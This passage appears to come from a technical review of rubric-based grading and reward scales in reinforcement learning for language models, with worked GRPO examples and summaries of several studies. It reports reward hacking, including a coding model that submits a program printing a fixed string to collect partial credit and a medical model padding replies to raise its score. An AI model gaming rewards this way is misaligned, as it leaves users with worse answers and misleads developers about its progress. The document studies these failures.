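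Huynh and colleagues also examined student essays that human graders had given both an overall score and separate scores for qualities such as organization and word choice. The separate scores are on a scale, so the results are evidence about splitting a grade into several criteria but not about yes-or-no verdicts. For persuasive essays, which had a complicated overall rubric, GPT-4o agreed with the human graders more closely on four of the five qualities than on the overall score. For two sets of responses to a reading passage, which had simpler overall rubrics, it agreed with them less closely on every quality than on the overall score when it graded each quality in a separate call without examples.

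Agreement among the experts mattered more than any of these choices. On InfoBench, GPT-4o's overall ratings had a tau of 0.79 on responses that all three experts rated the same, 0.56 where two agreed, and 0.22 where all three differed.

### RAND's comparison of five grading methods

In April 2026 the research organization RAND published a broader test, *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* by Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026). It compares five ways to have a language model apply a rubric:

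- **Single rubric:** one prompt contains the whole rubric, and the judge returns one score.
- **List of items:** the judge grades each item 0 or 1 in a separate call, and software adds up the results.
- **Criteria decomposition:** a model splits the rubric into weighted subcriteria, each with several levels.
- **Metaprompting:** a model rewrites the rubric in more detail before the judge uses it.
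- **Prompt optimization:** a program called DSPy searches for the prompt with the smallest error on synthetic answers.

Only the list of items uses yes-or-no verdicts. Dev and colleagues tested this method on two of their four datasets. One has 48 answers to specialized biology questions, with 1 to 22 items per question. The other has 70 records of AI agents trying to order DNA from a supplier, which experts graded from 0 to 6. The table shows the average distance from the experts' grades as a share of the grading scale, so lower is better.

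| Judge | Biology, single rubric | Biology, list | DNA orders, single rubric | DNA orders, list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.120 | 0.144 | 0.038 | 0.086 |
| GPT-4o | 0.131 | 0.146 | 0.045 | 0.076 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.152 | 0.136 | 0.041 | 0.086 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.175 | 0.148 | 0.105 | 0.131 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.263 | 0.155 | 0.060 | 0.081 |

On the biology answers, the list was more accurate than the single rubric for the three smaller models and less accurate for the two larger ones. Dev and colleagues suggest that small models struggle to apply many criteria at once. Errors also varied much less between judges with the list, from 0.136 to 0.155, compared with 0.120 to 0.263 with the single rubric. On the DNA orders, the single rubric was better for every judge. Most of these differences are within the margin of error, and the study's significance tests compare each method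 with a weaker baseline judge, not with the other methods.

Both methods in the biology comparison also use the same rubric, which awards one point per item and no partial points. The single-rubric judge reads the whole list and returns a total, while the list method uses a separate call for each item. The result is therefore better evidence about how many calls to make than about whether to write binary or graded criteria.

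Criteria decomposition had larger errors than the single rubric for all five judges on both datasets where the researchers tried it, 235 school essays and 596 chatbot responses to harmful requests. GPT-4.1's error was 0.136 with decomposition and 0.134 with the single rubric on the essays, but 0.235 and 0.098 on the harmful requests. Whether a chatbot complied with a harmful request is close to a single question, so nine graded subcriteria may have distracted the judges from it. The weights were also set using synthetic answers, and seem to have suited those better than real ones. With the same structure of subcriteria, GPT-4.1 mini had an error of 0.090 on synthetic essays and 0.142 on real ones.

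In the report's main result, the single rubric reduced error by 9 to 25 percentage points relative to the baseline judges. Those judges were an older model fine-tuned for grading and the very small GPT-4.1 nano, so the reduction doesn't measure how much splitting a rubric increases error.

GPT-4.1 with a single rubric graded 47 essays in 10 seconds for $0.19, while a non-expert human grader took five hours and cost $300. The model's error was also 3 percentage points lower. On the biology answers, the model cost $0.16 and a non-expert cost $240, with no significant difference in accuracy. Only three people graded each dataset, so the accuracy comparisons are rough. There is no cost figure for the list method, but it needs up to 22 calls per biology answer, and each call repeats the answer.

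Dev and colleagues recommend the single rubric as the default and suggest trying the list with small models or long lists. The list's error fell as the number of items grew, as it would if errors averaged out, but each of the longest lengths comes from only one question.

### Estimating quality from the pattern of verdicts

Adding up points discards the information about which criteria a reply met. In the drug rubric, a reply that only states the correct dose earns 5 points, and so does one that meets both of the other criteria. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) introduces Rubric Response Theory, which uses the whole pattern of verdicts to produce a reward for training.

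It starts from the familiar two-parameter model, with a difficulty $b_j$ (the threshold) and a discrimination $a_j$ for each criterion. A small neural network predicts both from the text of the prompt and the criterion, so the method also works on rubrics it hasn't seen before. For each reply, the algorithm then finds the quality that best explains the verdicts:

$$\hat\theta=\arg\max_\theta\left[\sum_j \log P(v_j\mid\theta)-\frac{\theta^2}{2}\right],\qquad P(v_j=1\mid\theta)=\Phi\big(a_j(\theta-b_j)\big)$$

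Here $v_j$ is the verdict on criterion $j$, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal curve. The term $\theta^2/2$ comes from initially assuming that quality follows a normal distribution, and it keeps the estimate finite when a reply meets every criterion. The estimate $\hat\theta$ is the reply's reward. After each training step, the algorithm updates the network with the new verdicts, because criteria become easier as the model improves.

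With the logistic curve, the order of the replies would depend only on the sum of the discriminations of the criteria they meet, so the method would amount to reweighting the criteria. The order also depends on the criteria's difficulty when the normal curve is used.

Suppose the three drug criteria have equal discriminations of 1 and difficulties of −1 for the dose, 0 for the side effects and 1 for asking about other medicines. (These values are invented.)

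| Criteria met | Score from points | Estimated quality |
|---|---|---|
| Dose only | 0.50 | −0.34 |
| Other medicines only | 0.20 | −0.25 |
| Side effects and other medicines | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Dose and side effects | 0.80 | 0.34 |

The method separates the two replies that tie at 0.50, but it ranks the one without the correct dose higher. It also ranks a reply that only asks about other medicines above one that only states the dose. This happens because the estimate doesn't use the rubric's points, which represent how much each criterion matters. It uses difficulty and discrimination, which determine how informative a verdict is about general quality. An easy criterion can be uninformative in this sense and still be the one that keeps the patient safe. Meeting an additional criterion always raises the estimate, though, so a reply never gains by leaving out the dose.

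#### Results in training

Yazdani and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B on four sets of rubrics (two scientific, one medical and one covering several domains), with GPT-5.5 as the judge. The model trained with the new reward met 1.7 percentage points more criteria on average than the one trained with the usual weighted points. The weighted score rose by the same amount, so ignoring the points during training did not visibly lower the average. On the medical set and one of the science sets, they also grouped the criteria by how often the untrained model missed them. The gain was 2.8 to 5.6 points in seven of the eight groups, including all the hard and very hard ones.

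The advantage did not carry over to two other models. Qwen3.5-2B met 59.2% of the criteria with the new reward and 59.4% with points, while Llama 3.1 8B met 53.8% with the new reward and 53.7% with points. Each condition had only one training run, so it is unclear how much of the 1.7-point gain another run would reproduce.

The method's ability to skip criteria may be a more practical benefit. A verdict is most informative when a reply of the estimated quality has about an even chance of meeting the criterion, so the algorithm can choose which criteria to judge next. When it judged only half of the criteria, the trained model's average score was within 0.1 points of the score achieved by judging all of them and using weighted points. On the medical set and the same science set, this roughly halved the number of judge requests and shortened each training step by 24% to 29%.

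#### Errors the model handles badly

The method assumes that, for replies of the same quality, the verdict on one criterion doesn't help predict the verdict on another. Criteria with similar wording violate this assumption. Among the most similar pairs, 14% to 24% had verdicts that matched more than the model could explain, compared with 10% to 12% expected by chance. The method can therefore count the same achievement twice, as adding points can. It also assumes a single underlying quality, which doesn't suit a rubric that rewards both brevity and thoroughness.

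The method's resistance to judge errors depends on how the errors are distributed. Yazdani and colleagues flipped some of the verdicts and measured how similar the training signal remained to the one from clean verdicts. They tested a version of the method with parameters fitted separately for each rubric. When the errors affected a random 30% of the criteria, this version beat a plain count of the criteria met by 5.1 points of similarity. It trailed the plain count by 0.8 points when errors in both directions affected all the criteria equally, and by 1.2 points when the judge was lenient towards longer replies. Such leniency makes a long reply look better on many criteria at once, which the model cannot separate from real quality.

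## How the scale changes the training signal

When developers use a rubric score as a training reward, the differences in score between a model's answers to the same prompt matter more than the size of any one score. The scale can therefore determine whether the model learns anything from a prompt, and whether half-right answers become more or less common.

### Group relative policy optimization

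Rubric training often uses *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), which researchers at DeepSeek introduced in 2024 for mathematics problems. The model in training, called the *policy*, writes several answers to one prompt, often eight. The judge gives each answer a reward $r_i$, and the algorithm converts the rewards into *advantages*:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

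where $G$ is the number of answers in the group. The algorithm then adjusts the model so that answers with a positive advantage become more likely and answers with a negative one become less likely. The further the advantage is from zero, the stronger the push. Every word in an answer gets the same advantage, so the algorithm can't reinforce the good half of an answer and discourage the rest.

Each answer's reward is compared only with the others in its group, so adding the same amount to all eight rewards, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, doesn't change the training signal. Some differences between rubric formulas therefore don't affect training. HealthBench's formula subtracts points when an answer commits a fault, while the reward in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds points when an answer avoids one. For any given rubric, the two scores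 differ only by a constant and a scaling factor, so they produce identical advantages. Raising negative scores to zero does matter, because answers with different negative scores then get the same reward.

### Half-met answers in two groups of eight

Suppose the reward depends only on the side-effects criterion. In one group of eight replies, three name two side effects but don't say when to call a doctor, and the other five do neither. On a strict binary scale, all eight score 0. Their standard deviation is therefore 0, training software sets every advantage to zero, and the model learns nothing from the group. *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (Ahmadi, Masnadi Khiabani and colleagues, 2026) uses this problem to argue for rewards that preserve partial credit.

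On a ternary scale, the mean is 0.1875 and the standard deviation is 0.242. The half-met replies get an advantage of (0.5 − 0.1875)/0.242, or +1.29, and the others get −0.77. Setting partial credit to 0.1 or 0.9 instead of 0.5 would not change the advantages here, because the distance from the mean and the standard deviation would change by the same factor.

Suppose in another group one reply fully meets the criterion, three half meet it and four don't meet it at all. The table shows the advantages in both groups.

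| Group | Replies | Strict binary | Ternary | Lenient binary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No full answer | 3 half met | 0 | +1.29 | +1.29 |
| | 5 unmet | 0 | −0.77 | −0.77 |
| One full answer | 1 fully met | +2.65 | +1.98 | +1.00 |
| | 3 half met | −0.38 | +0.54 | +1.00 |
| | 4 unmet | −0.38 | −0.90 | −1.00 |

(These figures divide by eight when computing the variance. Software that divides by seven gives advantages about 6.5% smaller.)

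In the group with one full answer, the strict and ternary scales both provide a signal, but they push the half-met replies in opposite directions. The scale therefore determines both whether a half-met reply gets a push and in which direction.

The value of partial credit matters in this group. If a group has $f$ fully met replies, $u$ unmet ones and any number of half-met ones, and partial credit is worth $c$, the half-met replies get a positive advantage when

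$$c>\frac{f}{f+u}$$

With one full and four unmet replies, the cut-off is 0.2, so half credit encourages half-met replies, while a credit of 0.1 would discourage them. As the model improves, $f$ grows and the cut-off rises. With four full replies, three half-met and one unmet, it is 0.8, and the half-met replies get −0.54 on the ternary scale. Half credit thus encourages half-met replies while complete failures outnumber complete successes, and discourages them once successes outnumber failures. A strict binary scale never encourages half-met replies because it scores them as unmet, while a lenient one scores them as fully met and so never discourages them.

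Half-met replies can have a negative advantage without teaching the model to stop naming side effects, because the full answer names them too. The sum of the advantages of all replies that contain a given element is a rough guide to how strongly that element is reinforced. In the group with one full answer, the replies that name side effects have a total advantage of +1.51 on the strict scale and +3.59 on the ternary scale. Only the full answer says when to call a doctor, and its advantage is +2.65 on the strict scale and +1.98 on the ternary scale. Strict grading therefore puts more of the reinforcement on the part most replies lack, provided at least one reply contains it.

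Splitting the criterion can have the same effect as a middle verdict. If naming the side effects gets one point and the advice about a doctor gets two, the half-met replies score a third. This is above the cut-off of 0.2, and their advantage is +0.26.

### How often scores tie

Ties are common when a yes-or-no reward is very hard or very easy to earn. If each reply independently has a 10% chance of fully meeting a criterion, all replies fail in 43% of groups of eight. If another 30% of replies half meet it, a ternary scale leaves only 1.7% of groups tied. A lenient yes-or-no judge, which passes half-met replies, does equally well at this stage. But once 60% of replies fully meet the criterion and 30% half meet it, all eight pass the lenient judge in 43% of groups.

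A rubric with several yes-or-no criteria also produces fewer ties than a rubric with one. If each response has an independent 10% chance of meeting each criterion, about 8% of groups are tied on the drug rubric, which has weights of 5, 3 and 2, compared with 43% for a single criterion. A middle level should therefore help most on short rubrics and on rubrics in which one criterion dominates.

### Final answers, overall ratings and rubrics

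In *Reward and Guidance through Rubrics*, Bi, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared three rewards on the same prompts. They trained two Qwen2.5 models, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, on about 10,000 questions, mostly in mathematics and science. Each model wrote eight answers per question and trained for 400 steps. For the first reward, software gave 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. For the second, which the paper calls a Likert reward, Qwen3-32B compared the whole answer with a reference and rated it from 1 to 10. For the third, the rubric reward, the same judge gave a yes or no on each criterion, and the reward was the weighted average.

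| Reward | Average over 12 benchmarks, 3B model | Average over 12 benchmarks, 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 36.8 | 44.6 |
| Correct final answer | 42.9 | 52.3 |
| Overall rating | 43.4 | 52.7 |
| Rubric | 43.6 | 53.7 |

All three rewards raised scores by 6 to 9 points. The two graded rewards, an overall rating and a rubric, both beat the all-or-nothing final-answer reward, but by at most 1.4 points. Bi and colleagues saved a checkpoint every 40 steps and reported the best one for each method, so a difference as small as the 0.2-point gap between the rating and the rubric on the 3B model could easily be luck. They report that most groups under the final-answer reward carried little information because so many answers scored zero, and that the overall ratings were noisy and made training unstable.

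OpenAI's o3 wrote the rubric's criteria from its own worked solutions, and they cover intermediate results and reasoning steps as well as the final answer. The rubric's advantage over the final-answer check may come from this broader content rather than its finer scale. The judge marked each criterion as either met or not met, so the experiment did not test a "partially met" verdict.

Their setup also had a length penalty of 0.1 for every extra 1,000 tokens (short pieces of text). Eight wrong answers of different lengths get different rewards even if the grader gives all of them 0, and training on them only teaches the model to write less. When answers tie on quality, a minor part of the reward can thus determine the update.

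#### A different order on medical questions

Ahmadi and colleagues compared two reward rules that Gunjal and colleagues had proposed. The first adds up weighted yes-or-no verdicts. In the second, the judge sees the whole rubric and gives a single rating. Ahmadi and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on heart-related questions and tested it on 500 heart-related conversations from HealthBench. They also tried two reward formulas of their own.

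| Reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (before training) | 0.362 |
| Weighted yes-or-no verdicts | 0.396 |
| Single overall rating | 0.412 |
| Share of points, plus a bonus for perfect answers | 0.498 |
| Share of points, plus a bonus for long rubrics | 0.502 |

Here the overall rating did slightly better than the weighted verdicts, the reverse of the result in *Reward and Guidance through Rubrics*. The difference is eight conversations out of 500, well within the margin of error. The two new formulas did significantly better than both older rules, and Ahmadi and colleagues attribute this to continuous rewards that keep partial credit.

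Their explanation doesn't fit the formulas very well. The plain weighted sum also gives partial credit, since an answer that meets 17 of 18 criteria scores close to 1. All three rules that use verdicts also use yes-or-no ones. The bonus for long rubrics can't explain the gain either. All answers to one prompt share a rubric, so the bonus multiplies their rewards by the same number, and GRPO cancels it when it divides by the standard deviation.

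The remaining differences between the formulas are smaller. The new formulas use the point value of each criterion instead of four fixed weights, and they treat faults differently. One raises the score to the power 1.2, which favors high scores a little more, and the other adds a jump in reward for perfect answers. Chance differences between training runs could also have contributed, because the significance tests account only for variation from the choice of test questions. The experiment shows that the reward formula can greatly affect the results, but the number of levels per verdict can't explain the difference.

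### Rounding a reward to 0 or 1

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Echo-N1*, found that discrete rewards worked better than continuous ones for training a companion chatbot to respond with empathy. They used WorldPM-72B, a model that scores answers, to estimate the probability that the chatbot's reply was better than a fixed reference reply. The continuous reward was this probability, and the discrete reward was 1 if the probability was above 0.5 and 0 otherwise.

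Training with the continuous reward soon led to reward hacking, where the measured reward rises without the intended improvement. The discrete reward delayed this. Zhang and colleagues show the delay in plots of the training runs but give no table of final scores, so the size of the benefit is hard to judge.

One reason rounding may help is that the advantage formula can magnify small differences in reward. Suppose the scorer gives eight replies probabilities of beating the reference that range from 0.90 to 0.97. The continuous reward turns these small differences into advantages of normal size, even if the reply with the most padding got the highest probability. After rounding, all eight rewards are 1 and the model doesn't change. The tie is useful here because it avoids training the model on differences that the scorer can't measure reliably.

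Before rounding, the reward was a probability rather than a degree of fulfilment, so the result is more relevant to probability-weighted scores than to scales with a described middle level.

### Exact match and word overlap

The cleanest comparison of binary and graded rewards comes from question answering. In *Knowing When to Ask*, Kumar, Wu and Suley (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to decide when to use a search engine or run code. Normally, the reward was 1 if the final answer matched the reference and 0 if it didn't. In one experiment, they changed only the reward, replacing it with *token F1*, which gives partial credit for words the answer shares with the reference.

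On 500 questions from each of five benchmarks, scored by exact match, the average was 48.2 with the graded reward and 48.0 with the binary one, but the effect differed by benchmark. The graded reward raised the score from 40.4 to 41.6 on HotpotQA and from 21.1 to 22.9 on MuSiQue, two sets of factual questions that require several searches. It lowered the scores on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and on FinQA, which requires calculations from financial reports.

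Word overlap measures progress reasonably well when the answer is a name or phrase, but poorly when a single word or digit changes the meaning. If the reference is "loss of 12.5 million dollars" and the model answers "gain of 12.5 million dollars", four of the five words match, so the answer earns 0.8 under token F1 even though it is completely wrong.

Kumar and colleagues used PPO rather than GRPO. PPO is an older algorithm that trains an additional network, the *critic*, to predict how much reward an answer will earn. It compares rewards with that prediction instead of a group average, so eight failures in a row don't automatically cancel out. A binary reward may therefore lose less information with PPO than with GRPO. Software computed both rewards, so the experiment also leaves out the noise that an LLM judge would add.

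### Three-level verdicts combined with other changes

Only one of these training methods, RLR³, lets a judge score each criterion 0, 0.5 or 1. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses it to train a model that answers questions about images. For criteria with an exact target, such as a number or a position in the image, a language model extracts the relevant part of the answer and software checks it. In the same call as the extraction, the language model grades the remaining criteria on the three-level scale. Software checked 61% of the criteria in the training data, which had about three criteria per question.

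Before adding up the scores, RLR³ stretches each criterion's scores within the group. The purpose is to separate scores that bunch together. A transcription with one mistake might score 0.99 and one with ten mistakes 0.91, which would hardly affect the total. For a criterion whose scores in the group run from $s_{\min}$ to $s_{\max}$, the new score is

$$\tilde s=\ell+(u-\ell)\,\frac{s-s_{\min}}{s_{\max}-s_{\min}}$$

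The lower end $\ell$ is 0 if the worst score is below a threshold and 0.5 otherwise. The upper end $u$ is 1 if the best score is above the threshold and 0.5 otherwise. With a threshold of 0.5, the two transcriptions get 1 and 0.5. If every answer in a group fails, none can get full marks, because the upper end stays at 0.5. With this threshold, verdicts of 0, 0.5 and 1 don't change, so the stretching affects only the scores computed by software.

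A middle level matters much more in a rubric with an all-or-nothing rule than in a plain weighted sum. Yu and colleagues label each criterion essential or additional, and set the whole reward to zero if an answer scores below 0.5 on any essential criterion or gets only partial credit on two or more of them. Suppose the dose and the side effects are essential in the drug rubric. The reply with the right dose and half of the side-effects criterion keeps its score of 0.65. If the judge had only two options and graded strictly, the same reply would fail an essential criterion and get 0 instead of the 0.50 it would get from a plain weighted sum. Under that strict grading, if no reply in a group fully met the side-effects criterion, all eight would get zero, even if they differed widely on the other criteria.

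Yu and colleagues compared RLR³ with training that used only a software check of the final answer. They used three sets of training questions and averaged the results over 15 benchmarks.

| Training questions | Final-answer check | RLR³ |
|---|---|---|
| ViRL | 76.4 | 77.7 |
| OpenMMR | 76.4 | 78.1 |
| DeepVision | 77.4 | 78.2 |

The untrained model scored 73.5. RLR³ was better with all three sets, but the comparison changes the rubric, the grading, the stretching and the rule about essential criteria at once. The paper's ablations, which remove one component at a time, test only the grading model. Yu and colleagues let it see the image or the correct answers, or had it give credit directly instead of passing values to the software, and measured how often it graded a fixed set of answers correctly. They didn't train a policy with binary verdicts on the judged criteria, so it's unclear how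 much of the 0.8 to 1.7 point gain comes from partial credit.

### Why the comparisons disagree

#### Noise in the judge's scores

GRPO divides by the standard deviation of a group's scores, which can turn tiny scoring errors into large updates. Suppose eight replies are equally good, but a continuous judge's scores for them vary by about 0.01. After the division, the typical advantage still has a magnitude of 1, the same as in a group with real differences in quality. A binary judge would probably give all eight replies the same verdict, which would leave the model unchanged.

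A middle level can cause the same problem. Suppose a judge wrongly marks 10% of replies that fail a criterion as "partially met". In a group of eight failing replies, there is a 57% chance of at least one such error, and if only one reply is misgraded, it gets an advantage of +2.65. Strict collapsing would discard the error. Random mistakes mostly cancel out over many prompts, but a judge that always gives partial credit to the same kind of empty phrase will train the model to use it.

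Graded verdicts should therefore work better with a reliable judge. Yu and colleagues trained their grading model, which raised its agreement with the reference labels on three-level criteria from 77.0% to 93.1%. Those labels came from several stronger models, not from people. Bi and colleagues used an ordinary Qwen3-32B for their ratings from 1 to 10. They also did not divide by the standard deviation. Leaving out this step keeps small scoring errors small but makes the value of partial credit matter in every group. In the group with three half-met replies and no full one, each half-met reply would get an advantage of +0.31 with half credit but only +0.06 with a tenth.

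#### How hard the prompts are

Partial credit adds the most training signal when complete success is rare, and researchers often choose training prompts in ways that favor partial credit. Bi and colleagues removed simple questions before training, and Yu and colleagues kept only questions on which the untrained model failed an essential criterion at least once in eight attempts. Ahmadi and colleagues dropped prompts with fewer than four criteria because short rubrics tend to produce uninformative rewards. On easier prompts, a final-answer check would less often give every response the same score because all of them are wrong, although it could also do so because all of them are right.

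The benchmark results only partly fit this explanation. For the 7B model in *Reward and Guidance through Rubrics*, the rubric reward beat the final-answer reward by 7.5 points on university physics problems, where the untrained model had scored 22.9. It did 2.3 points worse on MMLU, a broad knowledge test on which the untrained model had already scored 69.7. But for the 3B model, the rubric reward was 1.9 points better on both tests.

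#### What the extra levels represent

These studies use "graded" for quite different rewards: points for intermediate steps, a judge's overall impression, a probability of winning, and the number of matching words. Rounding a probability removes differences in the scorer's confidence, whereas rounding down the score of a half-complete answer removes credit for the part that was completed. The finding in *Echo-N1* that rounding helps is therefore consistent with the finding in *Knowing When to Ask* that partial credit helps on questions about facts.

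The same distinction applies to single criteria. A reply that names two side effects is more useful to a patient than one that names none, so it makes sense to reinforce it while full answers are still rare. A dose of "5" without a unit is no safer than no dose. If a reply with that dose earns half credit, GRPO will make such replies more common whenever more replies in the group give no dose than give a complete one.

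## Which behaviours each scale rewards

Suppose a model can reliably name two side effects of a drug but often gets the advice about calling a doctor wrong. It can leave the advice out, which gives a safe half-answer, or include it and risk failing the whole criterion. Let $v$ be the reward for the half-answer and $p$ the probability that an attempt at the full answer succeeds. If a full answer earns 1 and a failed attempt earns nothing, the attempt earns $p$ on average, so the half-answer pays better whenever

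$$v>p$$

| How the judge treats the half-answer | $v$ | The attempt pays better when |
|---|---|---|
| Strict binary: "not met" | 0 | $p$ is above 0 |
| Ternary: "partially met" | 0.5 | $p$ is above 0.5 |
| Binary, but the judge rounds up: "met" | 1 | never |

If the model's advice about when to call has a probability $p$ of 0.3 of being right, a strict scale favors including the advice, although seven patients in ten would get wrong advice. A ternary scale favors leaving it out. If the judge rounds up, the model gains nothing by learning when a patient should call.

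The right $v$ depends on how much the half-answer is worth, on a scale where a failed attempt is 0 and a full answer is 1. If wrong advice could stop someone from going to hospital when they need to, stopping after the side effects might be worth 0.8. If the advice is the main reason for the criterion, the same answer might be worth 0.1. A ternary scale sets $v$ at 0.5 in both cases.

If a failed attempt earns $g$ instead of nothing, the half-answer scores higher on average only when $p<(v-g)/(1-g)$. With $v=0.5$ and $g=0.25$, the break-even point falls from 0.5 to one third. If the reply keeps its half credit even when the advice is wrong, then $g=v$ and attempting the advice never lowers the score. Splitting the criterion in two has this effect, because the judge then scores the side effects separately from the advice.

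The earlier cut-off for half-met replies in GRPO follows the same rule, with $p$ as the success rate of the attempts in the group.

### Safe answers and guesses

In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) tested the rule with safe answers that earn a guaranteed reward. In one experiment, a small Qwen model could reply "I don't know" to grade-school maths problems. Before training, it was right on 70% of the problems it answered. When "I don't know" was worth about 0.90 of a correct answer, the model almost completely stopped answering. When it was worth about 0.75, the model kept answering, although the rule predicted it would stop.

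The likely reason is that $p$ can rise during training. In another task, the model had to decide whether a conclusion followed from a set of logical rules. It got a guaranteed reward for the safe claim that the conclusion followed, and a larger reward for showing that it didn't, if software accepted the demonstration. At first, 77% of demonstrations succeeded. When the safe claim earned 0.81 times the reward for a successful demonstration, all four runs drifted towards the safe claim and then recovered as the success rate rose to about 86%. In a control condition, demonstrations earned a random reward with the same average, so getting better at them didn't increase the reward. Every control run at this setting collapsed into the safe claim.

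Across seven combinations of task and starting model, the model was still making attempts at the end of every run that started with $p$ above $v$. Bottman and Oblomkov therefore suggest giving the safe answer little credit at first and more once the model has improved. However, their models already succeeded on most attempts before this training. A model that almost never succeeds may need partial credit early, because its scores would otherwise tie at zero.

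They also left out GRPO's division by the standard deviation. By their calculation, including it would have kept one model making attempts until the safe answer was worth as much as a full one. The rule is therefore a guide to the incentive, but it can't predict exactly when a model trained with standard GRPO will stop trying.

Setting the reward for the safe answer too low can also cause errors. Two models that checked computer programs could answer "correct" for a guaranteed reward, or "buggy" with an example of the bug for a larger one. When the average reward for attempting a "buggy" answer was three times the guaranteed reward, the share of correct programs that the models recognised fell from 80% to 45% for one model and from 74% to 52% for the other.

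A strict scale can also encourage guessing. *KARL* (2026) trained models on factual questions with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. Accuracy improved, but the models stopped admitting ignorance and gave many false answers. *TruthRL* (2025) instead gives 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. Shifting or rescaling all rewards by a constant doesn't affect GRPO, so these rewards are equivalent to 1, 0.5 and 0. Answering then has a higher expected reward than abstaining only when the model is more likely to be right than wrong.

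### When half credit stops progress halfway

Half credit can hold a model back even when trying for more costs nothing. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, explain this with a simplified model in which training raises an answer's *logit*, the number that determines its probability, at a rate of

$$\text{probability of the answer}\times\text{its advantage}$$

where the advantage is the answer's reward minus the average reward. Suppose 30% of replies are half-answers worth 0.5, 1% are full answers worth 1, and the rest earn nothing. The average reward is 0.16, so the advantages are 0.34 and 0.84. The half-answer's logit grows at a rate of 0.102 and the full answer's at 0.0084. Although the full answer earns twice as much, training reinforces the half-answer twelve times as fast.

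Shang and colleagues prove that the model can then get stuck on the mediocre answer for an arbitrarily long time if the best answer is rare enough at the start. Scoring the mediocre answer as a failure avoids the delay. But the proof treats answers as unrelated. When the mediocre and best answers have a lot in common, as a half-complete and a complete warning about side effects do, learning one doesn't necessarily block learning the other.

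One experiment trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model on prompts that each contained two constraints, such as starting the response with a verb. One reward gave 0.5 for each constraint the response satisfied, and the other gave 1 only if it satisfied both. When the model initially satisfied one constraint much more often than the other, partial credit sometimes taught it only the easier one, while the all-or-nothing reward taught it both. When the starting rates were similar, both rewards tended to work. In another case with very unequal starting rates, partial credit taught both constraints and the all-or-nothing reward failed. Unequal starting rates are a reason to check whether partial credit is teaching only the easier constraint, but they don't settle which reward to use.

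Each constraint was checked with a yes or no, so the partial credit came from adding up the results. The same is true in *AdvancedIF* (2025), which compared three rewards for training models to follow detailed instructions. Rewarding only responses that met the entire rubric gave a final score of 58.1, rewarding the share of criteria met gave 53.6, and an equal mix of the two gave 55.7. The paper notes that the all-or-nothing reward matches how instruction-following benchmarks are scored, which may have given it an advantage.

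Partial credit is easier to exploit when a model can earn it without making progress on the task. *Agnostics* (2025) gave a programming model 0.2 for code that ran without an error but produced the wrong output. The model often called its work a "draft" and submitted a program that ignored the problem and printed a fixed string such as "0". With $v = 0.2$, such a program earns a higher average reward than trying to solve a problem that the model solves less than a fifth of the time. The model passed fewer tests than one trained without the partial reward.

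### Binary judges that round up

Half-answers can earn reward on a binary scale. If a judge accepts 40% of them as complete, their average reward is 0.4, even if the judge's instructions are to fail answers with missing parts.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured how often a model in training benefits from such mistakes. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical and scientific questions, once with GPT-4o-mini as a weak judge and once with GPT-OSS-120B as a strong one. Every verdict was binary, and the judge was instructed to fail a criterion if any part of it was missing. A panel of three stronger models then graded the same responses.

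Every 25 training steps, the researchers examined the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met since the last check. They counted a new credit as wrong if all three panel members rejected it. Under the weak judge, the share of wrong credits rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. Under the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend.

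Across the four runs, the judges wrongly gave credit 53,447 times. In 36% of these cases, the judge gave credit for a compound criterion when the response met only part of it. In another 35%, it credited something the response never stated, and in 29% it accepted a related idea or a mention of the general topic. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, so it accounts for most of the cases, but the three kinds of mistake occurred in nearly the same proportions for both. A language model sorted the cases, so the percentages are approximate.

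The model trained under the weak judge also stopped improving on HealthBench after 200 steps. Its score fell from a peak of 0.293 to 0.277 by step 450, while the score under the strong judge kept rising to about 0.32. Each combination of subject and judge had only one run, but two larger models trained on the medical questions with the weak judge showed the same growth in wrong credits.

The experiment can't show whether a middle option would have helped. A judge with that option might have marked these half-complete responses "partially met", which would have halved their reward. It might also have given half credit to responses that the binary judge correctly failed.

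### When cheap points make up for a missed requirement

A model can also raise its score without fooling the judge. In a weighted sum, criteria *compensate* for one another, so a reply that misses the most important requirement can make up the points by meeting several easy ones. In the drug rubric, a reply can make up for a missing dose by meeting the other two criteria.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) scored models trained on medical questions in two ways. *Coverage* is the ordinary HealthBench score, which uses criteria specific to each conversation. *Appropriateness* uses separate criteria that physicians wrote and that training never used, such as whether the reply states an emergency referral clearly. Training a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on summed binary verdicts raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 but lowered appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. When a user wrote "My baby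 has a fever", the trained model replied with almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case, one of which required it not to bury the referral in a long text.

The reward favoured naming more items even before training. The researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recorded how the reward changed on a 100-point scale. Naming one more relevant item, with no analysis, added 7.3 points. Deleting the key recommendation lowered the reward by only 0.9 points, about as much as paraphrasing an answer changed it. Recommending a risky test that the patient didn't need did not lower the reward.

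#### Groups in which every criterion must hold

The paper's remedy is to sort the criteria into two to five groups, such as ruling out emergencies, examining the patient and deciding what to do next. A group earns its points only if the reply satisfies everything in it:

$$\tilde R=\frac{\sum_k \tilde w_k\prod_{i\in I_k}q_i}{\sum_k\tilde w_k}$$

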